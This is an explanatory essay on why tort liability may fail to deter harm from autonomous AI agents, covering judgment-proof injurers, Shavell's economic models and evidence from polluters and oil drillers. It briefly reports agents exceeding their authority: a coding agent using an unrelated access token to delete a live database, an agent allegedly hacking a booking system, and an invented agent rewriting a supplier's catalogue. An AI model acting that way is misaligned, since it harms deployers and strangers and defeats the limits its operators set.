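# Why liability may fail to deter harm from autonomous AI: unpayable damages, unreachable operators, diffuse harms and unprovable causation

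## How liability is meant to work, and who stands behind an AI agent

Liability law determines who pays when one person's conduct harms another. For accidents, most of that law is tort law. A tort is an act, or a failure to act, that causes harm for which a court will order a remedy, usually money, called damages. The victim who sues is the claimant, and the person they sue is the defendant.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents place orders, change files and move money, so they can harm strangers without any person having chosen the harmful step. The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as the way to keep AI safe, which makes tort law especially important in the United States, but experts warn that American law may not cover agents that go rogue (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI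 liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

Tort law has two main aims, compensation and deterrence. (The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) adds punishment as a third.) Compensation alone would be a poor reason to keep the system, because ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply. The economist Steven Shavell cites estimates that legal fees, court costs and the parties' own time come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Shavell (2008) concludes in *Liability for accidents* that if lawsuits did nothing to make anyone careful, it would be best to drop them and leave compensation to insurers. The case for relying on liability therefore depends largely on deterrence, and it is weak where liability cannot deter.

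### What a claimant must show

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the claimant suffered an injury of a kind courts recognise, and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test) and that the link was direct enough, which usually means that a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm. If a driver reading a phone hits a cyclist and breaks the cyclist's leg, the cyclist can prove all four elements. If the cyclist had already broken that leg in a fall a minute earlier, the driver would be just as careless but would not have caused the break.

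Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, even if they took reasonable care. Courts apply it mainly to unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives or keeping wild animals, and are slow to add new ones (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

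Product liability sits between the two. The seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, and the victim need not prove carelessness. This liability is strict for manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. For design defects, however, courts commonly ask whether the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to asking about negligence. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, points out that harmful AI outputs mostly come from training, so courts will usually treat them as design defects. No American state court has clearly settled whether software is a "product" at all, which is why Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. In the European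 Union, the revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in December 2026, expressly covers software.

### Why paying for harm should prevent it

A simple example shows the economic argument for liability. Suppose a firm runs software with a 10 per cent chance each year of destroying $100,000 worth of a stranger's data. An automatic check costs $2,000 a year and cuts the chance to 4 per cent. Having a person approve every change as well costs another $3,000 a year and cuts it to 2 per cent. The check prevents $6,000 of expected harm for $2,000, so it is worthwhile for society. Adding the approver prevents another $2,000 of expected harm but costs $3,000, so on these figures it is not worthwhile.

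A firm that must pay for all the harm it causes bears the same costs itself. It expects to lose $10,000 a year with no precautions, $6,000 with the check (the price of the check plus $4,000 in damages), and $7,000 with both precautions, so it buys only the check. In general, an injurer who expects to pay for all the harm will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

Negligence also gives the firm a reason to buy the check. American courts can use the Learned Hand test, which counts a defendant as careless only if the missing precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under that test, reasonable care means buying the check, so a firm that buys it spends $2,000 and owes nothing more, while a firm that skips it faces the full $10,000. Negligence is harder for the court to apply, because it must decide which precautions were worth taking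 and then find out which ones the firm took. As Herbosch allows, companies also care about their reputations and sometimes about right and wrong, but these figures cover only the incentive that the threat of damages adds.

It all depends on the firm expecting to pay. If the firm thinks it will pay in only one case out of five, the check saves it $1,200 a year in expected damages and still costs $2,000. The firm goes without, although the check is worth exactly as much to everyone else as before. For liability to deter as intended, four conditions must hold:

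1. The injurer can pay the damages in full. (Lawyers call an injurer who cannot *judgment-proof*.)
2. The victim can find the injurer and bring it before a court.
3. The harm is of a kind for which courts award damages, and somebody has good enough reason to sue over it.
4. The claimant can show that the injurer caused the harm.

The substance of this list is old. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed formally that injurers take the right amount of care only if their assets cover the harm and a suit is certain to follow it. That paper represents both widely scattered harm and harm of untraceable origin with a single number, the probability of suit. For AI agents, the two are better treated separately because they need different remedies. A victim who cannot find out whose agent did the damage gains little from compulsory insurance, and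 a public register of agents does little for a million people who have each lost a dollar. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing about the companies that build the most capable models, identify much the same weak points: the causal chain, the company's resources, and harm spread over many victims or several jurisdictions.

### The layers behind one action

An AI agent cannot bear legal responsibility under US law, as PYMNTS explains in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). In California, a 2025 statute also prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. Liability therefore has to fall on a person or company, and half a dozen of them may be behind a single action.

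| Layer | Controls | Can know |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer**: trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it | Training, built-in safeguards, terms of access | Its own test results; the requests that reach its servers, if it hosts the model |
| **Fine-tuner**: trains the model further for a narrower use | The added training data, and so any safeguard that the new training weakens | How the adapted model performs; little about the original training |
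| **Scaffold maker**: writes the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools and runs it in a loop | Default permissions, when the agent stops to ask a person, what the logs keep | How the code works; usually nothing about a given run on someone else's computer |
| **Tool provider**: supplies a service that the agent calls, such as email or payment | What the tool can read or change | The calls that arrive, without the purpose behind them |
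| **Deployer**: puts the system to use | The choice of model, scaffold and tools; access rights; the off switch | The business and what is at stake in it; rarely why the model produced a given step |
| **User**: sets the goal | The instruction, and any approval along the way | The request and the result |
| **Third-party victim** | Its own backups and access controls | The damage; often not that an AI system was involved |

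One company can occupy several rows. When an individual runs an agent, the user is the deployer, and a large AI company may train the model, write the scaffold and host both. But the rows often belong to unrelated parties. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 study, no single entity controls the whole chain. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all of them relied on just three families of models. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related items they looked for, so an outsider trying to learn what went wrong has little public information to start from.

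When an AI agent causes a loss, several parties may have been able to prevent it, and each can blame the others. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model. The company operating the assistant could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have refused to let software with known faults spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, but they make no firm recommendation about which.

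Herbosch places liability primarily on the developer, who can generally avoid harm at the lowest cost. The developer chooses the training data, design and safeguards, and models are too opaque for others to spot defects easily. Herbosch would hold users liable when they understood the risk, such as a doctor who relies on a diagnostic tool knowing its error rate. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead places final responsibility on the end user for having used the chain at all, though it gives the coordinating software around the model a duty to protect the user and resolve any problems involving third parties.

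Making users liable is a poor way to deter harm if they cannot control the risk. Software providers have in some settings pushed the management of risk onto users who lack practical control over it, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Such users cannot make the model safer by taking more care, so they can respond to the threat of damages only by giving up the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that liability for a failure in one layer should fall on whoever controls that layer. This rule is sensible when one layer fails by itself, but many agent accidents require several layers to fail together, and the rule does not specify how to divide damages among the several defendants.

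Existing doctrine offers some ways to hold the deployer liable. An employer must pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, and also for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising them. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply these rules to firms that delegate work to AI agents. Liability for careless choice or supervision transfers easily enough, because it concerns what the firm did. The employer's automatic liability is harder to transfer, because it requires the employee to have committed a tort, and software is not a person who can commit one. Gabison and Xian also expect developers and users to divide the risk by contract. Such a contract can settle who reimburses whom, but a stranger whose records the agent has wrecked is not a party to it.

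*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (October 2026) found no legal regime that divides responsibility among the model provider, the scaffold vendor, the tool operator, the deployer and the human reviewer. It also found no court ruling on an agent's act as such.

### The purchasing-agent case

In this invented case, one accident involves every layer except the fine-tuner. Two people run a firm that sells spare parts for coffee machines. The firm has $50,000 in the bank and no insurance that would cover such an accident. The owners set up a purchasing agent on an office computer to do their ordering. It runs on a commercial model, and the firm pays the model's developer for each request. The owners downloaded the scaffold for free from a public site, where volunteers maintain it as open-source software. Three outside companies supply the tools: one reads and sends email, one converts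 suppliers' price lists into a standard table, and one places orders through suppliers' online systems. The owners instruct the agent to keep the shelves full at the lowest price.

One Friday night a supplier's system rejects an order because the conversion tool has shifted a column in the supplier's latest price list and the part numbers do not match. The ordering tool has a password that lets it edit the supplier's catalogue as well as order from it, because the supplier issued broader access than anyone needed. The model generates a command to "correct" the catalogue, the scaffold runs it without asking anybody, and 9,000 part numbers change. The supplier ships the wrong parts for six days. Restored records, replacement goods and lost sales cost it $400,000, and 3,000 of its other customers lose about $40 each in time and postage.

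Real accidents have come close to this. In April 2026 a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database, as Brinsa recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026). The harm there fell on the company that deployed the agent, but Axios describes an Australian case in which it fell on a stranger. A user asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else.

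In the purchasing-agent case, can whoever owes the $400,000 pay it? If only the two owners owe it, how much reason did the threat of that bill give them to be careful when they set up the agent? Can the supplier trace the edits to the owners? Could it take the scaffold's volunteers to court, some of whom use pseudonyms and live abroad?

A court might treat a corrupted catalogue as damaged property or as a purely financial loss, and American courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for the second. It is also unclear why any of the 3,000 customers would sue over $40.

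It is also unclear whose conduct caused the harm. The model generated the command, the conversion tool supplied the bad table, the scaffold did not require approval, the owners let the agent run unwatched, and the supplier gave out the password. Even if the scaffold had required approval, one of the owners might have clicked "yes" anyway on a Friday night.

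## Being unable to pay: the judgment-proof problem

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls people judgment-proof if they can't pay in full the damages for which they are, or would be, held liable. Lawyers sometimes use the term more narrowly, for people with no assets at all. By Shavell's definition, even a company worth billions is judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. So are the two owners in the purchasing-agent case, who have $50,000 in the bank and face a $400,000 bill from a fairly ordinary accident.

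The threat of damages still works against someone who has the money but refuses to pay, except to the extent that they hope to hide assets, because the claimant can ask a court to seize a bank account or order a sale of property. A statutory cap, by contrast, limits what the injurer owes, however rich it is. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, for instance, limited the liability of an onshore facility to $350 million, according to Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*. A legislature can repeal a cap, but changing the liability rules does not give an injurer without assets the money to pay. Economists often analyse caps and inability to pay together because both limit what the injurer can lose.

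Software makes it easy for a small firm to cause a loss far beyond its means. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes companies that sell automated legal help, many of them young and short of funds, which can serve thousands of users at little cost. A program that gets a filing deadline wrong may give the wrong date to everyone who asks, whereas a lawyer's misreading would harm one client. If a start-up with $1 million costs 10,000 users $1,000 each, it owes ten times what it has. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that for firms with considerable assets, inability to pay matters only in large catastrophes.

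### Shavell's model

Let *x* be the injurer's care, measured by what it costs, and *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm *h*, and the injurer's assets are *y*, which is less than *h*. The total cost to society is

*x + p(x)h*,

and the efficient level of care, *x\**, makes this sum as small as possible. At *x\** one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

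Under strict liability the injurer should face the same sum, but it cannot lose more than it has. It therefore minimises

*x + p(x)y*

and stops taking care sooner, because each accident avoided saves it only *y*. Shavell's illustration is an injurer with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Care rises with assets, and an injurer with few enough assets takes none. (The formula is for an injurer who cares only about average losses. Shavell's proofs also cover people who dislike risk.)

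In the purchasing-agent case, leave aside the 3,000 customers who lost $40 each and suppose the agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing the supplier's $400,000 loss. The owners could cut that to 2 per cent by reading through its orders every evening, which takes time they value at $2,000 a year. This would prevent $12,000 of expected harm a year, so they ought to do it. But they have only $50,000 to lose, so reading the orders would reduce their own expected loss by just $1,500 a year, from $2,500 to $1,000. That is less than the value of their time, so they let the agent run unwatched. Under strict liability, they would have a financial reason to read the orders only if they had more than about $67,000 to lose.

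Judgment-proof injurers also engage in too much risky activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it stands to lose only the $100 million. The owners are in the same position on a small scale. If the agent saves them $6,000 a year in wages, they gain by running it, even though it costs society $10,000 a year in care and expected harm with the nightly reading in place.

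The owners also have little reason to insure. Full cover against a 5 per cent annual chance of a $400,000 claim would cost $20,000 a year at a fair premium, which equals the average payout. Seven-eighths of that would cover the $350,000 that the owners could not have paid anyway. Shavell proves that even people who dislike risk will buy no cover if their assets are below a critical level. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurance can correct the problem only if the law requires it. Shavell shows that even compulsory insurance can do so only if insurers can see how careful their customers are.

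A negligence rule changes the owners' choice, because due care removes their whole expected loss, whereas under strict liability it removes only part of it. If a court would treat the nightly reading as reasonable care, reading costs the owners $2,000 and frees them from liability, while not reading costs them $2,500, so they read the orders. Owners have reason to do so if their assets exceed $40,000, compared with $67,000 under strict liability. Shavell proves more generally that negligence leads injurers to take due care at a level of assets where strict liability still leaves them short of it. Injurers with assets below the negligence threshold ignore the standard and behave as they would under strict liability.

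Legal costs can eliminate even this advantage. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, assume that the injurer's own lawyers get paid before the victim does. If a trial would cost each side $30,000, the owners would have at most $20,000 of their $50,000 left for the supplier, which would have to spend $30,000 to get it. The supplier therefore does not sue, so the owners face no penalty and neither rule gives them a reason to read anything.

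### Precautions that limit the damage

In Shavell's model, care changes only the chance of an accident. Many precautions with AI agents instead limit the size of the harm, such as backups, a ceiling on spending, or a setting that stops the agent after it has changed 100 records. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) finds that insolvency weakens the incentive to take care more for precautions of this kind. For example, an injurer might have assets of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of an accident. If it drops a precaution and the harm from an accident rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24. The injurer's own expected loss remains 10, because an accident would take all its assets in either case.

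A ceiling on edits that cut the supplier's loss from $400,000 to $100,000 would therefore save the owners nothing. One that cut it to $20,000 would save them $30,000 in an accident, because they could then pay the bill and keep the rest. In the simple version of this model, where limiting the damage is the only precaution available, the injurer either takes efficient care and stays solvent or takes no care at all. If it can also make accidents less likely, it may drop the damage-limiting measures and spend more than the efficient amount on prevention, because prevention protects its own assets.

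Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use the same distinction to separate poverty from being hard to find. A rich injurer whom victims trace one time in eight expects to pay $50,000 for a $400,000 accident, just as the owners do, so it has the same reason to prevent the accident. But it also has some reason to make the accident smaller, because it pays an eighth of every dollar of harm on average, while the owners have none until the harm falls below what they own. When an injurer is both poor and hard to find, the effects usually compound. If the supplier could trace the owners only one time in four, their expected loss from leaving the orders unread would fall from $2,500 to $625.

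### A developer with $5 billion

Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability for catastrophes caused by the most capable AI models because negligence can deter better when damages could bankrupt the developer. In one example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in either of two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the more profitable release would cause $5 trillion in damage and the other $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, it may escape liability by choosing the safer one. If the developer has $500 billion, being sure of escaping liability would be worth $5 billion to it, or 1 per cent of its assets.

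That example concerns the size of the harm, where strict liability is weakest. Ramakrishnan's more detailed example concerns the chance of harm. A developer with $5 billion has a 2 per cent risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe if it does nothing. It can choose one of three safety regimes. The table treats the price of each as a total and gives all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
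|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the developer does best with the basic one because it multiplies each risk by $5 billion instead of $200 billion. Strict liability therefore achieves half of the available reduction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and gives the developer no incentive to reduce the risk further.

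Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely it expects the court's idea of reasonable care to follow the reductions in risk. For the advanced regime this can be right. If the court's standard is the advanced regime, the developer can meet it for $50 million and owe nothing, or fall back on the basic regime at an expected cost of $60 million. It complies. (If each price is an addition to the one before, the advanced regime costs $60 million in all and the developer has no reason to prefer either.)

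The claim fails for the comprehensive regime. Meeting that standard costs the developer $200 million, while ignoring it and adopting the basic regime costs $60 million. No other way of awarding damages would help, because a developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million. Yet a court applying the Learned Hand test should choose the comprehensive standard, because moving from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. Even if the court applied the law correctly, the developer would choose the basic regime, as it would under strict liability.

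This is a case of a more general result. *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) shows that a court can get more care from an injurer that cannot pay full damages by setting a lower standard. The best standard is efficient care if the injurer would rather meet it than risk its assets, and otherwise the highest level of care it would choose to meet. This developer would meet any standard costing up to $60 million, which includes the advanced regime. But the court would have to accept as reasonable the omission of a precaution worth more than five times its cost. And if the developer met the standard and the catastrophe happened anyway, the victims would get nothing, whereas strict liability would at least give them the developer's $5 billion.

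Negligence with the correct standard does have an advantage if the developer is richer. On the same figures, it leads the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime once the developer has $30 billion, while strict liability does so only from $37.5 billion. Between those amounts, Ramakrishnan's argument holds even if the standard isn't softened. Below $30 billion, the developer makes the same choice under either rule.

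The argument also depends on how predictable courts are. Ramakrishnan suggests that, with stakes this high, even a modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability would matter to a developer. In the trillion-dollar example, an improvement of ten percentage points is worth $500 million to a developer with $500 billion, but it would not change the choice of the developer with $5 billion. Even if a court were certain to call the basic regime careless, that developer would move to the advanced regime only if it thought that doing so gave it a better than 60 per cent chance of being excused. Ramakrishnan separately proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from a model's seriously bad behaviour, or make the developer disprove it, and describes the chance of escape that would then remain as small. This proposal would make negligence easier for victims to prove, but it would also remove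 much of negligence's advantage near insolvency.

Economists usually defend strict liability on the grounds that it makes injurers pay for the risks that remain after they have taken care, which discourages activities not worth those risks. Insolvency weakens that argument too. The developer with $5 billion would release a model worth $100 million to it under either rule, although the release costs society at least $400 million in precautions and expected harm. The release should not happen unless it benefits other people enough to make up the difference.

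### When care costs money

In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, MacMinn (2002) agrees with Shavell that negligence produces more care than strict liability when precautions take effort or attention, at least among people who dislike risk. When the injurer has to pay for precautions, however, MacMinn finds that strict liability produces more care, for companies as well as individuals. Since AI developers pay for their safety measures, this result appears to contradict Ramakrishnan directly.

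Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest describe the underlying difference in terms of pockets. In a two-pocket model, such as Shavell's, the injurer pays for care out of one pocket and damages out of another, so care leaves the money available to victims unchanged. The owners' evenings are an example. So is a statutory cap, which stays where it is however much the injurer spends on safety. In a one-pocket model both payments come from the same assets. An injurer that spends *x* on care has only *y − x* left for its victims and expects to pay

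*x + p(x)(y − x)*.

Spending on safety costs an injurer who cannot pay full damages slightly less than it appears to. If an accident happens, the injurer would have lost that money anyway, so a dollar spent on care has an expected cost of 1 − *p(x)*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. Victims bear the rest by receiving less compensation. Miceli and Segerson, who simplify a 1990 model by the economist T. R. Beard, call this a subsidy to care.

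The subsidy can even lead to too much care. Suppose a firm with $100,000 has a 40 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $22,000 device would halve that chance. The device prevents only $20,000 of expected harm, so society is better off without it. But the firm expects to lose $40,000 without the device and $37,600 with it (the $22,000 price plus a 20 per cent chance of losing the remaining $78,000), so it buys the device. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) argues, however, that excess care arises only under "quite specific assumptions", even in theory.

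The subsidy alone does not make strict liability better than negligence. Miceli and Segerson find that even when care costs money, negligence produces efficient care over a wider range of assets. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan explain that MacMinn reaches a different result by also accounting for causation. Shavell assumes that a careless injurer must pay for every accident it has, but in law the injurer can escape liability for an accident that would have happened even with due care. Tortious-aspect causation requires the carelessness itself, not just the conduct as a whole, to have caused the harm.

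The causation requirement removes much of the threat for owners who leave the orders unread. Their agent has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident each year, but reading the orders would have prevented only three accidents in five. If the court can tell which ones, the owners expect to pay $1,500 a year instead of $2,500. Reading takes effort they value at $2,000, so they stop reading. Negligence now induces care only from owners with at least about $67,000, the same threshold as under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan prove that the two rules always have the same threshold when care costs no money and affects only the chance of an accident.

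If the owners instead pay $2,000 in cash for a monitoring service, strict liability works slightly better than negligence. The subsidy lowers the assets at which they would buy the service to about $65,300. Under negligence the figure is still about $66,700, because owners who buy the service meet the standard and have no damages for the subsidy to reduce. MacMinn's ranking is right here, but the difference is small because accidents are rare. For a catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance, the subsidy is worth one cent on the dollar, so the difference is smaller still. In Ramakrishnan's example the subsidy lowers the developer's expected costs under strict liability from $60, $75 and $205 million to about $59.9, $74.8 and $204.8 million, and the developer still chooses the basic regime.

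Causation matters far more than the subsidy in that example. Suppose the legal standard is the advanced regime, the case in which a negligence rule seemed to work. A developer with only the basic regime has a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, but half of that risk would remain even if it had met the standard. If the developer is liable only for the other half, its expected cost is $35 million, including $10 million for the basic regime. Complying would cost $50 million, so the developer keeps the basic regime, as it would under strict liability.

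Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar example still holds despite this objection. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that when care reduces only the size of the harm, negligence keeps its advantage over strict liability, with or without the causation requirement. Even if the developer had to pay only for the extra $4 trillion in harm caused by its careless release, it would lose everything it owned. The claim that negligence gives better incentives near insolvency is therefore strong for containment, spending limits and other measures that keep an accident small. It is weaker for precautions that make accidents less likely, because it then depends on a standard the developer can afford and on courts holding a careless developer liable without asking whether care would have helped. A legal presumption that carelessness caused the harm would restore some of the advantage Shavell found for negligence.

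### Whether firms reason this way

All these results assume an injurer that calculates its expected losses and acts on them. Ramakrishnan accepts that real defendants may be less rational, but replies that the assumption is most reasonable for sophisticated companies and that the stakes are large enough to influence even an imperfectly rational one. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best practices for testing and safeguards offers some protection against ruin. Under strict liability, Ramakrishnan says, the lawyer can't make that argument, and decisions pass to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risk.

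This is overstated for precautions that prevent accidents. Under strict liability, the lawyer can still point out that spending $10 million on the basic regime halves the chance of ruin. The lawyer can offer immunity only under negligence, and that offer depends on correctly guessing what a jury will call reasonable. The calculation also requires somebody to know that a safety regime cuts the risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A developer that believed its risk was a tenth of the true figure would see a tenth of the benefit from the same precaution, however rich it was.

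People may also be more careful than the model predicts. The owners might dread losing their business far more than an average loss of $2,500 a year suggests. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that dislike of risk can lead injurers to take too much care under strict liability, while negligence gives them no reason to go beyond the standard. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of several studies which found that lawsuits deter companies more by damaging their reputations than by making them pay. However, a bankrupt company has no future customers to worry about, so reputation adds least deterrence for the accidents that would ruin it. Its managers will still need jobs, which gives them a reason to be careful, but that reason has little to do with the size of the damages.

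Some of the remedies Shavell considers do not rely on the injurer's money. A regulator can require safety measures before the activity begins, but it must know which measures to require, and a firm that follows the rules still does not pay for the harm that remains. The threat of prison can deter people who have no assets to lose, at a considerable cost to society. Shavell is more doubtful about requiring firms to have a minimum level of assets. If a chemical plant might cause losses of several million dollars but its expected losses are only $100,000, requiring $2 million in assets would shut out firms that could easily cover the expected losses.

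### When no court or claimant would be left

Some of the harms that people fear from advanced AI would leave no court, no claimants and no money to divide, unlike the $200 billion catastrophe, which leaves claimants $5 billion. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the law professor Weil calls a harm "practically non-compensable" if nobody can sue over it or collect the judgment. Human extinction is the extreme case. The people responsible would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but Weil observes that this incentive is weaker than the harm warrants, since extinction would also kill eight billion people and prevent all future civilisation.

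If a developer can't pay a judgment in full, a richer one could have paid more of it, and so could an insurer, up to the limit of its own funds. But if nobody can bring a lawsuit, the expected payment in Shavell's model is zero whatever the developer's wealth, *y*, so the prospect of damages deters a rich developer no more than a poor one. Negligence then deters no better than strict liability, because a developer that would never have to pay gains nothing by escaping liability.

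In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. If so, developers would have too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, even if liability worked perfectly for every accident they could pay for. Weil therefore proposes that courts charge developers for those risks in advance, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the victims survive to sue and the developer can still pay.

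## Who cannot pay: evidence from other industries and from AI companies

In theory, people who can't pay for the harm they might cause take too little care to prevent it. This is hard to test because poor firms differ from rich ones in other ways. A small company's plant might leak because its equipment is old or its staff are inexperienced, rather than because the company couldn't pay the full damages. The best evidence comes from changes in the law that altered how much some firms could lose but didn't affect similar firms.

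### Polluters whose parent companies stopped paying

A 1980 American law requires companies to pay to clean up toxic sites they have polluted, even if a site closed years ago. A clean-up on the government's priority list costs $43 million on average, and many subsidiaries don't have that much. When a subsidiary could not pay, some federal appeals courts held its parent company liable if the parent controlled it or just had the power to control it. The Supreme Court rejected those tests in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998 and ruled that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself.

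Courts in other parts of the country already used a narrow test, so the ruling changed little there. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) uses plants in those areas as a comparison group. Its data cover 6,953 parent companies, with an average of nearly three subsidiary plants each. It makes comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that use the same chemicals, so a parent's financial problems or falling demand for a chemical should not distort the result.

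In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parent companies had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by 5–9 per cent relative to the comparison plants. They also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modified equipment, by 15–17 per cent. Output and employment did not measurably change, so higher production does not explain the extra pollution.

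The increase in pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay its own bill. Investors seem to have valued the protection, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1 per cent around the time of the oral arguments. The increase also came mainly from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest that these companies may have wanted the money for more urgent needs. But a shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation, because the same parents' plants in the comparison areas did not change in the same way.

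An effect of 5–9 per cent is modest, but the average includes many plants that could have paid for their own clean-ups, so their incentives hardly changed. It also measures only the effect of losing the parent company's money, not the whole effect of being unable to pay. Large companies can also run out of money. The government claimed clean-up costs of $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered a fraction of its claims.

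### Texas oil drillers who had to post a bond

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a change in the opposite direction. Oil and gas operators in Texas must plug their wells when production ends, but a small operator could go bankrupt and leave its wells to the state. Texas had required many operators to pay only a small annual fee. A law passed in 2001 required them to post a bond, a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the state if the operator does not, of $25,000 to $250,000 depending on how many wells they had. The rule reached operators at different times, so Boomhower could compare those that already needed a bond with those that did not yet.

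The working version of the paper reports that about 6 per cent of producers left the industry immediately, most of them small firms with poor environmental records. Among the firms that stayed, the smallest 80 per cent cut their oil production by about 4 per cent on average, while the largest 20 per cent, which produced most of the oil, did not change theirs. Small firms also did much better on environmental measures, including those related to groundwater contamination. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production, and some high-cost production stopped altogether.

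Neither a shortage of cash nor screening by insurers accounts for the firms that got a bond, stayed in business and polluted less. A bond costs money up front, so some of the firms that left may have been short of cash. Insurers can also turn away customers with bad records, which would remove the worst operators even if nobody became more careful.

In the two studies, output fell among small drillers but did not change among the polluting plants, probably because their costs differ. Akey and Appel note that the cost of limiting ground pollution is often fixed, so it doesn't affect how much a plant should produce. But a driller's plugging costs rise with each additional well.

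### Hazardous work in small firms

A company can also choose to have few assets. If a large company leaves its most dangerous work to a small supplier, a claimant may be able to collect only from the supplier. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for this in American industries that exposed workers to dangers whose effects appear years later. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 per cent between 1967 and 1980.

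This evidence is weaker than that from the other two studies. Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries with each other, and small firms may multiply in a hazardous industry for reasons unrelated to liability. Their result also does not show that the small firms were less careful than large ones would have been.

### What carries over to AI

All three studies support the prediction that some firms respond to a limit on what they can lose, but their percentages don't carry over to AI. A chemical plant produces waste every day, and its managers know which equipment would reduce it. A company that releases an AI agent may have no record of serious accidents from which to estimate the risk or the value of a precaution.

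The finding about fixed costs may also apply to AI companies. Testing a model before release costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. If an AI company with few assets cuts spending on testing, the cut may not show in its sales.

*Bestfoods* would not protect a developer that trains a model and runs it on its own servers, because that developer operates the system itself. The ruling is more relevant to a company that puts a risky product into a subsidiary and stays out of the subsidiary's daily business. It interpreted an environmental statute, but it rests on a general principle of American company law that a parent does not owe its subsidiary's debts merely because it owns the subsidiary.

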